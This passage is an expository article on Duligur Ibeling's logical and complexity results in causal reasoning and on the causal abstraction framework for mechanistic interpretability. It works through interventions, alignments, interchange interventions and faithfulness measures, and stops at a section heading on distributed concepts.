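# Duligur Ibeling on causal abstraction as a formal foundation for interpretability

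## Ibeling's work and the causal models behind it

Duligur Ibeling, a logician and computer scientist with a doctorate from Stanford University, studies the mathematics of causal reasoning. Most of his papers cover what one can express and prove about causes in general, and how much computation the reasoning takes. One paper, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), deals with neural networks and sets out a mathematical basis for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm a person can follow.

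A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training fixes its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies, and each input then produces activations, the intermediate results on the way to an output. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in an obvious sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about such a system. But a table of weights and activations explains very little to a human reader. It is often easy to write a short algorithm, in ordinary concepts, that gives the same answers as the network on some task. The question is when such an algorithm accurately describes what the network does, rather than only matching its answers.

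### Career and authorship

Ibeling's first publications were two 2018 papers about asking "what if?" of a computer program. He wrote *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) with Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) adds chance to the same kind of program. A year later, *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) turned to situations in which nobody can list the things to reason about in advance. Clark Barrett and Icard supervised Ibeling's 2024 doctorate in computer science. His dissertation, *Probabilistic causal logics*, contains theorems on the expressive power and complexity of causal languages. *Causal Inference as a Logical Problem* (Icard, 2024), a talk abstract, describes the wider programme of stating problems of causal inference precisely as problems of logic.

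Stanford University's profile page for Thomas Icard lists Ibeling as one of three postdoctoral researchers Icard sponsors. The newest courses on the page are from 2025–26, so it does not confirm where Ibeling works in the current academic year.

Most of his work is joint. ML Anthology's *Ibeling, Duligur*, an index of machine-learning papers, lists six publications, all co-authored with Icard. Five have no third author, and the sixth is the 2025 interpretability paper, on which Ibeling is the second of eleven authors and Atticus Geiger and Icard are the corresponding authors. Its preprint, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), first appeared in January of that year under another title, with only Geiger, Christopher Potts and Icard as authors. Ibeling is listed as an author on the July 2024 version, so the project of applying causal abstraction to networks seems to predate his part in it. The paper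 has no statement of who contributed what, and nothing on record shows which parts are his, though as a logician he may have supplied some of the more abstract algebra. He appears to have given no talk and made no public remark on interpretability or AI safety, so his papers are the only guide to his views.

### A causal model in miniature

Suppose a strongroom door has two keys, A and B. When both keys turn, a latch L opens, and when the latch opens, so does the door D. Each of the four is a variable with the value 1 (turned, open) or 0. The keys are inputs, the latch is an intermediate variable and the door is the output. Two rules complete the description:

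- L = A × B
- D = L

This is a causal model. It consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, the rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The mechanism of an input variable is just a constant, which the user of the model overwrites to supply an input. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the mechanisms determine the causal arrows between variables, so no separate diagram is needed. Key A is a direct cause of the latch because changing A changes L under at least one setting of the other variables, here B = 1. Once the inputs have values, a model without loops has exactly one solution, an assignment of values that satisfies all the mechanisms.

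An intervention replaces a mechanism. Suppose the guard turns key A and nobody turns key B, so L = 0 and the door stays shut. Then a burglar wedges the latch open. In the model, the rule L = 1 replaces L = A × B and every other rule stays the same, so the new solution has D = 1 and the keys keep their old values. Intervening differs from observing because someone who only sees the latch open may conclude that both keys have turned, while someone who forces it open learns nothing about the keys. Replacing a mechanism with a constant is what Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces it with a different rule, such as one that lets either key alone open the latch.

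The value the door would take that evening under a given intervention is a potential outcome. It is 1 if the latch is forced open and 0 if the latch is held shut. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of causal inference, traces the idea to work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. Each unit (a patient, say) has one potential outcome for each level of the treatment, and the causal effect for that unit is a comparison between them, such as the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without. That evening, the effect of the latch on the door is 1 − 0 = 1. The effect of key A is 0 − 0 = 0, because key B is unturned and the door stays shut whether or not key A is turned. On an evening when somebody has turned key B, the effect of key A is 1.

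Statisticians who work with potential outcomes treat them as basic, while in the door model they follow from mechanisms. According to the survey, the two approaches are formally equivalent under some common assumptions. Some of Ibeling's later theorems are about what those assumptions mean.

### Networks and other programs as causal models

A neural network fits this definition almost exactly. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The mechanism of an activation is the arithmetic that produces it, typically a weighted sum of earlier activations followed by a simple nonlinear function. To intervene, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one or more activations, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

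Consider a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units, g and h, both compute the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of g and h, with a weight of 0 on g and 1 on h. It matches the strongroom door on all four input combinations.

Causal questions about such a system are unusually easy to answer. A researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed and compare the outcomes, whereas a doctor who treats a patient never learns how that patient would have fared untreated. Geiger and colleagues write that the small-scale variables of a network, unlike those of the weather, brains and economies, can be measured and manipulated perfectly, so claims about the network's structure can be strictly tested by experiment. They also leave probability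 out of their theory because an ordinary network run is deterministic.

Treating a program as a causal model is less straightforward than it looks, however, and Ibeling's first papers are about this step. In 2018 Ibeling and Icard defined intervention for an arbitrary program as setting the chosen variables to the chosen values, then running the program while ignoring any instruction to overwrite them. Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway makes no difference in the door model, but it can for programs in general. In their example, Alf is in trouble, and his neighbours Bea and Cam will each help only if the other is not already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody, and sets out, so both arrive. If Bea's variable is instead held at "going to help" from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. So "if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both help" is true, but "if Alf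 were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would help too" is false.

Logicians had treated the inference from the first claim to the second as a basic rule of causal reasoning, called composition or cautious monotonicity. One can keep the rule by giving every variable a time stamp, so that "Bea is going at the first glance" and "Bea is going in the end" become separate variables. Ibeling and Icard thought time stamps were too much to require in every case, partly because people often use programs whose internal order they don't know. They imagined an image generator that paints clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but leaves out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

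That passage is the closest Ibeling's early work comes to the later work on interpretability. The 2018 paper includes generative neural networks among the programs it covers, treating them as black boxes on which we know how to intervene even if we do not understand their causal details. It also mentions a proposal by other researchers to make counterfactual analysis a standard of interpretability. The interventions it describes for such networks control the input, whereas those in the 2025 paper act on the network's internals.

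Ibeling's solo paper extended the definition to programs that use chance. Such a program reads from an endless tape of coin flips. Once the flips are fixed, the program is deterministic, so every what-if claim about it is either true or false. The probability of a claim is the share of coin-flip sequences on which it is true.

In the 2019 paper, Ibeling and Icard then consider what structure a generative program needs before it is even a candidate for a causal model. Their running example is a radar operator who sees some blips and does not know how many aircraft lie behind them, but can still sensibly ask whether two would have come dangerously close had there been five more aircraft. No fixed, finite list of variables covers every such question. Ibeling and Icard therefore allow infinitely many variables, but require that each depend only on variables earlier in time, and that holding variables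 at the values they would have had anyway change nothing. They also require the program to produce a solution under every computable intervention. They proved that, with these restrictions, programs and systems of equations support exactly the same what-if claims, and the usual causal rules, including composition, hold again. An ordinary feedforward network has the required order by construction, because each layer computes from earlier layers and writes each activation once, so its code can safely be treated as a set of causal equations.

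### The idea of causal abstraction

The network and the simple algorithm are both causal models, one detailed and one coarse, so whether the algorithm is a true account of the network depends on how the two models relate. The informal idea of causal abstraction is that a researcher should get the same result whether they intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome into the coarse one, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model.

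The small network shows why the test has to involve intervention. If someone claims that the unit g plays the part of the latch, recording activations cannot refute the claim, because g has the latch's value on every input. But if we give the network the input (1, 0) and overwrite g with 1, the output stays at 0 because the weight on g is zero. In the door model an open latch means an open door, so the claim is false. If we overwrite h with 1 instead, the output becomes 1, as it should, and the network agrees with the door model in this way for every input and both values of h. Geiger and colleagues similarly point out that a successful probe, a small model trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, does not guarantee that those activations play any causal role in the network's behaviour.

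The idea came from research on causal models rather than from AI interpretability. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two models at different levels of detail describe the same system. For example, one can model a litre of gas as some 10²² moving particles or by its temperature and pressure, and both models should predict the same result when someone heats the gas. In their example of a failure, researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from diets that raised it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease, so a coarse model that includes only total cholesterol cannot assign a single effect to raising it.

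Their positive definition, the exact transformation, needs two translations, one from detailed states to coarse states and one from detailed interventions to coarse interventions. For every detailed intervention on an agreed list, applying it in the detailed model and then translating the resulting states must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and applying it in the coarse model. The translation of interventions must also meet two further conditions. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that it represents something a person could actually do. And if one detailed intervention extends another, as removing both light bulbs from a room extends removing only the first, the same relation must hold between their coarse versions.

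Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that this definition is too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities, or of how interventions translate, can hide real differences between two models. In one of their examples, whether the coarse model works depends on which interventions are allowed. Ninety-nine voters fall into three groups of thirty-three, a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements, and the coarse model keeps only the group totals and the winner. This works as long as the only permitted interventions are on the advertisements. If an intervention can also set the third voter's ballot, it is unclear how to translate it into a model that has only group totals.

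Beckers and Halpern responded with a series of stricter definitions. The first requires the detailed and coarse models to agree whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. In the next, the translation of states determines how interventions translate, which could previously be chosen. The strictest, constructive abstraction, sorts detailed variables into separate clusters and assigns each cluster to one coarse variable. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful in practice. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews the field from Rubenstein and colleagues through Beckers and Halpern to later versions in category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them.

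The complaint about probabilities is weaker than it was. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) offers a framework that avoids it by requiring consistency under intervention independently of the probabilities, and the problem hardly arises for a deterministic network. The complaint about translating interventions bears directly on interpretability, because a researcher who can freely choose how to match the network's states to an algorithm's can make a poor description fit. Beckers himself reviewed the 2025 paper for the journal and is credited in its acknowledgements with improving it.

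The clusters in constructive abstraction also do not fit neural networks neatly, because each detailed variable can belong to at most one cluster. Interpretability researchers commonly find that a single concept is spread over many neurons and that the same neurons take part in several concepts. Geiger and colleagues set out to remove this limitation by first re-describing the activations in new coordinates and then forming the clusters there.

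## Theorems on what causal reasoning can express, infer and compute

Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on what would happen under interventions. Between 2020 and 2024, Ibeling and his co-authors proved general results about claims about interventions: how much more they can express than claims about observed data, when data can show whether they are true, how hard it is to compute with them, and what happens to them when detailed variables are merged into coarse ones.

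### Three levels of causal question

The causal hierarchy has three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. We can use past observations to judge whether the water pipes will freeze again this winter. Whether they will freeze if we keep the heating on is a question about an intervention. If the heating was off and the pipes froze, whether they would have frozen with it on is a counterfactual question. Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, gave each level its own formal language, which made it possible to prove how the levels differ.

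The observational language has terms such as P(Y = 1), the probability that Y is 1. The interventional language adds P([X = 1] Y = 1), the probability that Y would be 1 if someone set X to 1. The counterfactual language also allows combinations, such as the probability that, for the same individual, Y would be 1 if X were set to 1 and 0 if X were set to 0. In each language, a formula compares sums and products of these probabilities.

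A short interventional formula can distinguish two causal models that no observational formula can. Suppose that in one model a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In the other, the coin sets Y, and X copies Y. In both models, X and Y always agree, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. But if someone sets X to 1, Y is certain to be 1 in the first model and has only a probability of 1/2 of being 1 in the second.

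Interventions and counterfactuals differ in a similar way. Ibeling and Icard adapt an example, retold here with a drug. The patients fall into three equal groups, and nobody can tell from outside which group a patient belongs to.

| Patients | Model A, with drug | Model A, without | Model B, with drug | Model B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | ill | well | ill | ill |
| Group 2 | well | ill | well | ill |
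| Group 3 | well | ill | well | well |

In both models, a third of patients are ill with the drug and two thirds are ill without it, so even a perfect randomized trial would give the same result for both. But the drug harms a third of patients in Model A and none in Model B.

Ibeling and Icard also gave axioms for each language. For the counterfactual language, these cover ordinary logic, basic probability and sixteen rules for arithmetic with polynomials, plus a rule that excludes causal circles. In the simplest case, this rule means that if changing X would change Y for some individuals, then the probability that changing Y would change X is zero. The axioms are sound and complete, meaning that a statement follows from them exactly when it is true in every model.

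The proof of completeness starts from a formula that the axioms do not refute and constructs a model in which it is true. Each probability in the formula is written as a sum of the probabilities of complete descriptions, which list the value every variable in the formula would take under every relevant intervention. This turns the formula into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities of the descriptions. By the Positivstellensatz, a 1974 theorem of algebra, either such a system has a solution in real numbers or an algebraic identity shows that it is contradictory. Such an identity could be written out as a refutation from the axioms, and the axioms do not refute the formula, so the system has a solution. The model picks a description at random with the probabilities in the solution, and each description fixes a set of mechanisms.

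One of the facts they derive from the axioms is a well-known formula of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that smoking (X) affects cancer (Y) only through tar in the lungs (Z), and that hidden factors such as genes may affect both smoking and cancer but have no direct effect on tar. Then

P([x] y) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The left side is the probability that a person would get cancer if made to smoke, and the right side contains only observed frequencies. For each level of tar, one takes the cancer rate at that level, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their actual proportions, and weights it by how common that level is among smokers.

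Completeness guarantees a derivation for anything that follows from a finite list of assumptions, but not for everything that follows from an infinite list. It does not help establish whether the assumptions are true, and the smoking example relies heavily on them.

### What experiments leave open

Without assumptions, observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. Experimental data, however, are sometimes enough to determine all counterfactuals. For example, if a system has no randomness, each intervention has one certain result, so the results of all possible experiments determine every counterfactual. Ibeling and Icard, with Elias Bareinboim and Juan Correa, showed that cases where experiments are enough have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random has no chance of being one. Ibeling and Icard later proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal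 Inference* (2021) that these cases are also negligible in a topological sense, which bears on what data can confirm.

The argument uses open sets. A hypothesis about probabilities is open if, whenever it is true, it stays true under any small enough change in the probabilities. "This coin is biased" is open, because a coin with a 51% chance of heads is still biased at 50.9%. "This coin is exactly fair" is not open, because the slightest change makes it false.

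Openness matches a natural idea of statistical verification. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, whose chance of accepting it never exceeds a fixed bound when it is false and approaches 1 when it is true. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is biased is verifiable, but the hypothesis that it is fair is not, because any run of tosses that fits a fair coin also fits one with a minute bias. Genin and Kelly had shown that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open ones. Ibeling and Icard extended this result to experimental data, under the generous assumption that the investigator gets a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at every step.

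Ibeling and Icard prove that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a meager set. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set in it, and a meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. For example, a single point on a line is nowhere dense, so the fractions, which are countable, are meager in the number line. Every interval contains fractions, but they never fill one. In the spaces of probabilities that Ibeling and Icard study, a meager set contains no open region, so data cannot verify that the truth lies in it.

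A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose nobody ordinarily takes a certain drug. Half the population would recover with or without it, and the other half would stay ill either way. Now change a small share ε of the population from each half, so that one group would recover only with the drug and the other only without it. Half the population would still recover if everyone took the drug, and half would if nobody did, so every experiment gives the same result as before. But the probability that a person would recover with the drug and not without it has risen from 0 to ε.

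The same trick works whenever two things hold among the people who ordinarily go without the drug: some but not all of them recover, and some but not all would recover if they took it. It can fail only if one of these shares is exactly none or exactly all, and a tiny change in the probabilities is enough to upset an exact equality. With more variables, the change must also escape every experiment on the other variables. Ibeling and Icard proved that it can, even when the investigator knows the order in time of all the variables. (Saminul Haque found a gap in the published version, which they have since corrected.)

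It follows that experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let us answer every counterfactual question from experimental data. An investigator may still have good reason to accept such an assumption, such as expert knowledge, and some counterfactual questions may be answerable without one.

Meager cases can also be very important in practice. A trained network with its input held fixed normally has no randomness, so it belongs to the exceptional set in which experiments settle every counterfactual. Engineers know this from how they built the network, without needing statistics. The theorem's limits on medicine or economics therefore do not carry over to experiments on a network's activations.

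### How hard the reasoning is

The axioms guarantee that a derivation exists, but not that anyone can find it in reasonable time. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) studied this problem in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* through satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given formula is true in some model. A conclusion follows from assumptions exactly when no model makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false, so we can also use a method for deciding satisfiability to check whether a conclusion follows.

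NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, one can ask whether any number x greater than 1 satisfies x² − x − 1 = 0, and the answer is yes, because the golden ratio does. ∃ℝ includes all of NP, and whether it is strictly larger was an open problem when Mossé and colleagues wrote. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Finding weights that bring a neural network's training error below a given threshold is complete for ∃ℝ.

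Mossé and colleagues found that the difficulty of deciding satisfiability depends on how much arithmetic a language allows, and that adding causal vocabulary makes no difference. Satisfiability is NP-complete if formulas can only compare or add probabilities, and ∃ℝ-complete if they can multiply probabilities or even just compare conditional ones. Both results hold for the observational and counterfactual languages, and therefore for the interventional language in between.

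Multiplication matters because it can force a probability to be irrational. Suppose that the probability of A and B both happening is 1/2, and that the probability of A given B equals the probability of B. Then P(B)² = 1/2, so P(B) = 1/√2. A satisfiable formula that only adds probabilities has a model in which they are all rational.

Causal vocabulary does not make satisfiability harder to decide, because one can translate causal terms into probabilities of ordinary events. Probability can treat a complete description of what would happen under each intervention as an event. There are exponentially many such descriptions, but by a fact of linear algebra, any satisfiable formula has a model in which the number with positive probability is at most the length of the formula. A certificate of satisfiability can therefore consist of those descriptions and a causal order for the variables. A computer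 can quickly check that the descriptions fit the order, and then replace each causal term with the probability of ordinary events.

These are worst-case results, and they cover only the last stage of an investigation, the step from assumptions and data to a conclusion. Mossé and colleagues point out that finding reasonable assumptions and expressing them formally can itself be difficult. Causal knowledge is still harder to obtain than statistical knowledge, as the topological theorem shows.

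Pearl's smoking formula uses a summation sign, and without one a short expression can become exponentially long. Ibeling, Icard and Mossé (2024) showed in *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* that when the full counterfactual language includes summation and every variable has a fixed, finite number of values, satisfiability is complete for a larger class, succ∃ℝ. A typical problem in this class is like one in ∃ℝ, except that a small circuit encodes the system of equations, which may be enormous. Van der Zander and colleagues had already proved the same for observation and intervention, so the levels are again equally hard.

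The smoking formula holds however many levels of tar we distinguish. To express that generality, a language needs free variables and no fixed limit on the number of values. Ibeling and colleagues observed that satisfiability for such a language is undecidable, even if it has no causal vocabulary. This follows from a 2023 theorem by Li that no algorithm can always tell whether a set of conditional independence statements implies another such statement.

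However, the levels differ for languages with addition and summation but no multiplication, which Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues studied in *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2025). Satisfiability for these languages is complete for NP^PP at the observational level, PSPACE at the interventional level and NEXP at the counterfactual level. Each of these classes contains the one before, and most researchers believe that each is strictly larger. The translation by Mossé and colleagues covers only the interventions that a formula mentions individually, whereas a short summation can range over exponentially many. So causal reasoning is no harder than probabilistic reasoning for several natural choices of formal language, but this does not hold in general.

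### Potential outcomes without mechanisms

All these results assume structural causal models, in which potential outcomes follow from mechanisms. Many statisticians instead use the Rubin causal model, which is in effect a table with a row for each individual and a column for each potential outcome the investigator defines. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) worked out when mechanisms could have produced such a table.

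They use two principles, each of which applies to one individual at a time, possibly with some other variables already held fixed:

- Composition: if Y would be y and Z would be z, then Z would still be z if someone also set Y to y.
- Reversibility: if setting Z to z would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make Z equal z, then Y would be y without either intervention.

A structural model can represent a Rubin model exactly when all the missing columns of the table can be filled in so that the completed table obeys both principles. It is not enough for the existing columns to obey them. Ibeling and Icard describe a drug trial in which everybody takes what the doctors assign. A share ε of the patients would recover if they were made to take the drug, but would not recover if their assignment were also fixed, whatever the assignment. No entry in the table breaks either principle, but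 the table has no column for what the assignment would be if only the drug were set. Whatever value goes there, composition implies that also fixing the assignment at that value would not affect recovery, but for these patients it would prevent recovery.

This affects a standard method for trials in which some patients ignore their assignment. The method estimates the drug's effect on those who comply by dividing the effect of assignment on recovery by the effect of assignment on taking the drug. In the example this gives 1/2, while the true effect is 1/2 + ε. The method needs an extra assumption, which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had introduced as notation. Ibeling and Icard showed that this assumption follows from composition and another of the method's standard assumptions, so people who use the method are in effect relying on something like a structural model.

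They suggest that composition fails when a coarse variable hides a detail that matters. Suppose a woman takes one aspirin and feels well, but would have felt unwell on two. A coarse model records both doses as "took aspirin". If the table's only entry for an intervention on aspirin comes from the double dose, then in the coarse model she took aspirin and feels well, but would have felt unwell if someone had made her take it. This violates composition, although the detailed model behind it is consistent. (The aspirin story retells their abstract example, which has a three-valued variable.) Total cholesterol, the coarse variable in the diet studies, has the same flaw.

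They prove that every Rubin model, however badly it violates the two principles, is a constructive abstraction of a Rubin model that a structural model can represent. The proof gives each intervention in the table its own copy of every variable, so that different interventions never conflict, and adds one more set of copies for the case of no intervention. Each copy has an extra value that means "not in use". An intervention switches on its own set of copies, which take the values that the table prescribes, and all the others stay out of use. Reading each variable from the copy in use recovers the coarse model.

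This construction works for any table, so it is not evidence that a real system has hidden details of this kind, and it does not show what they might be. Researchers who study a neural network, by contrast, already have the detailed model. An ordinary feedforward network obeys composition at the level of its activations. If a coarse description of the network violates composition, so that setting a variable to the value it already has changes the output, the variable probably groups together activations with different effects.

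## The definition of a network implementing an algorithm

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm only if the two agree after every intervention that the researcher knows how to translate from one to the other. This excludes coarse descriptions of the network that fail because they group together activations with different effects.

### The equation

Let M be the detailed model and M* the coarse one. Let τ be the translation of states from M to M*, and ω the translation of interventions. Solve(M under I) stands for the solution of M after the intervention I. M* is an exact transformation of M if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

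τ(Solve(M under I)) = Solve(M* under ω(I))

In words, intervening and then translating must give the same state as translating and then intervening.

For the strongroom door and its small network, the equation holds if τ determines the latch's state from the hidden unit h, but fails if τ uses g, which has no effect on the output. Overwriting g with 1 can then produce a state that τ translates to an open latch and a shut door, while the translated intervention opens the door.

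This is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues without the probabilities and with a wider range of interventions.

### Alignments

An exact transformation may still mix the variables up, so that no particular part of the network corresponds to the latch. Constructive abstraction, the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, rules this out by requiring a separate cluster of network variables for each variable of the algorithm. An alignment specifies these clusters and puts any remaining network variables in a leftover cluster. It also gives each assigned cluster a rule for converting its values into values of the corresponding algorithm variable. These rules determine both τ and ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under an alignment if the equation holds for the resulting τ and ω.

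The rules may be partial. In the door example, the rule for h covers only the values 0 and 1. A researcher could set h to 7, but that setting has no translation, so the definition does not cover it.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to three operations in a row:

- Marginalization drops the ignored variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Variable merge turns each cluster into a single variable.
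- Value merge treats some of that variable's values as the same.

They illustrate the operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units hold x₁ − x₂ (or 0 if that is negative), x₂ − x₁ (likewise) and x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum, so the inputs 5 and 3 give (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5. Marginalization drops the third unit, and the output then takes x₁ and x₂ directly from the input. Variable merge combines the other two units into one variable, which has the value (2, 0) for the inputs 5 and 3. Value merge reduces this variable to a single bit, which is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The result is a readable algorithm that outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ otherwise.

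The algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but the last step does not satisfy the paper's own definition. If we keep the inputs at 5 and 3 but overwrite the merged variable with (0, 8), the value it takes for inputs 2 and 10, the network outputs (0 + 8 + 5 + 3)/2 = 8. In the algorithm, the bit becomes 0 and the output is x₂, which is 3. The results disagree because the bit discards the size of the difference between the inputs, and the network's output depends on that size.

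A value merge is safe only if the merged values have the same effects. In a standard example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird is trained to peck at anything red. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" loses nothing, because the bird would peck at either. Saying that red causes the pecking is also a better description than saying that crimson does.

### A network built by hand

The main worked example in the paper is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, and then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

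Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out this algorithm. Each shape is a pair of numbers, such as (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon. In the first hidden layer, four neurons compare the first pair of shapes. Two compute the left shape's numbers minus the right's, and two compute the right's minus the left's, with any negative result replaced by 0. All four are 0 exactly when the shapes match. Four more neurons do the same for the second pair.

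Let p be the sum of the first four neurons and q the sum of the other four. The second hidden layer computes p, q and the difference between them, and the first of the two outputs is

|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a very small positive number. The other output is always 0.

| Pairs that match | p and q | First output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | both 0 | 0 | True |
| One | one is 0 | ε times the other, slightly above 0 | False |
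| Neither | both positive | about −2 times the smaller | True |

The first output is therefore positive exactly when the right answer is False. But the paper labels it the "True" output and says the network answers True when this output is larger than the other, and False otherwise. As written, this rule gives the wrong answer on every input, including those where both pairs match and the outputs tie at 0. The printed weight matrices also lack their minus signs. These are mistakes of presentation. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, the paper's companion notebook, has working code that includes the minus signs, treats the first output as False, and adds a bias of 10⁻¹⁴ to the other output to break the tie in favour of True.

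The alignment assigns the first four neurons to Y₁ and the next four to Y₂, and it ignores the second hidden layer. To label the neurons' values, one runs the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. A pattern in the first four neurons is labelled True if it occurs when Y₁ is True, and False if it occurs when Y₁ is False. If one pattern received both labels, the alignment would already fail. Because of this labelling, the intermediate variables automatically agree on ordinary runs, so testing the alignment requires interventions.

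The test uses interchange interventions, which run a model on a base input while setting some internal variables to the values they take on a source input. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which the answer is False, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Copying the values of the first four neurons from the source changes p from 0 to 1.581, while q stays at 1.617. The first output falls to about −3.16, and the network answers True. In the algorithm, the same intervention changes Y₁ to False. Y₂ is already False, so the algorithm also answers True.

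There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. An interchange intervention on one comparison needs a base and a source, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations. An intervention on both comparisons can use two different sources, so there are 81³ = 531,441. The notebook tests a random sample of 2,048 interventions, with twenty random objects in place of the three shapes, and the network passes every test.

For the three shapes, it is easy to check every intervention by hand. The output depends on the first-layer neurons only through p and q, each of which can only be 0, 1.304, 1.581 or 1.617. The interventions therefore reduce to sixteen cases, and the table lists them all.

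A network built to implement the algorithm shows that an ordinary network can meet the definition, and it gives researchers a case with a known answer for testing their tools. It is not evidence that training produces such networks. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it implements the algorithm. To find out, they had to use distributed alignment search, a method that searches for a suitable alignment.

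### Degrees of faithfulness

The equation either holds or fails, and a trained network will rarely satisfy it exactly. The usual graded measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Suppose a researcher assigns only two of the hand-built network's first four neurons to Y₁, the two that compare the shapes' first numbers. No two of the three shapes share a first number, so a probe trained on these two neurons would detect with perfect accuracy whether the pair matches. But if the base pair does not match and the source pair does, the interchange sets these two neurons to 0 while the other two still indicate a difference. The network then computes its answer as if the pair did not match, and that answer differs from the algorithm's.

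This happens for 2/9 of all combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 7/9, or 78%. Interchanging neurons that have no effect would still score 5/9, or 56%, because the source often agrees with the base. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that an irrelevant part of the network would get.

IIA is a special case of what Geiger and colleagues call approximate transformation. The general measure leaves open how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the results. In one of their examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the coarse one works only in tens. The coarse sum is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45 of 100 cases, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error, here 10, instead of the average.

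The paper leaves the choice of measure open because the right one depends on the purpose. For safety reasons, people may need a perfectly faithful account of a network on some kinds of input and care less about others. An average over all inputs could hide the failures that matter to them.

### Existing methods as special cases

Geiger and colleagues use this framework to restate more than a dozen interpretability methods that predate it. The restatements differ mainly in how much of an algorithm each method tests.

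LIME, a popular way to explain a single prediction, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. It scores the fit by the average distance between the two models' outputs on those inputs. This is an approximate transformation in which the only interventions are changes to the input, and each model amounts to one arrow from input to output. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside. Its designers present this as an advantage, but it also prevents LIME from testing claims about internal structure.

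Ablation disables part of a network, for example by setting some activations to zero or to their average, to see which abilities get worse. The corresponding coarse model has an input, an output and a switch. The model gives the network's normal output when the switch is off and the predicted damaged output when it is on. No variable in this model represents the values of the concept the researcher is trying to remove, so an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

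Activation patching usually means an interchange intervention on a network, though the term sometimes covers ablations too. Researchers often use it to test whether the input affects the output only through one hidden layer. The coarse model is then a chain from input to layer to output. This model is correct if copying the layer's activations from another input changes the output exactly as switching to that input would. To test a particular algorithm, a researcher also has to say what the activations represent and predict the result of each interchange.

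Fitting methods into the framework is useful because it lets one compare their coarse models and see what a successful result would establish. The fit is not much of an achievement by itself. For example, the coarse model for ablation copies the network's normal output, so it explains nothing about normal behaviour.

The same comparison distinguishes understanding a network from controlling it. Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. If some activations have the same value for every input, an interchange intervention on them never changes anything, but steering them to a new value might change the output a great deal. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis gives a researcher some control over a network, but that successful steering need not reveal how the network reasons.

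### Concepts spread over many neurons

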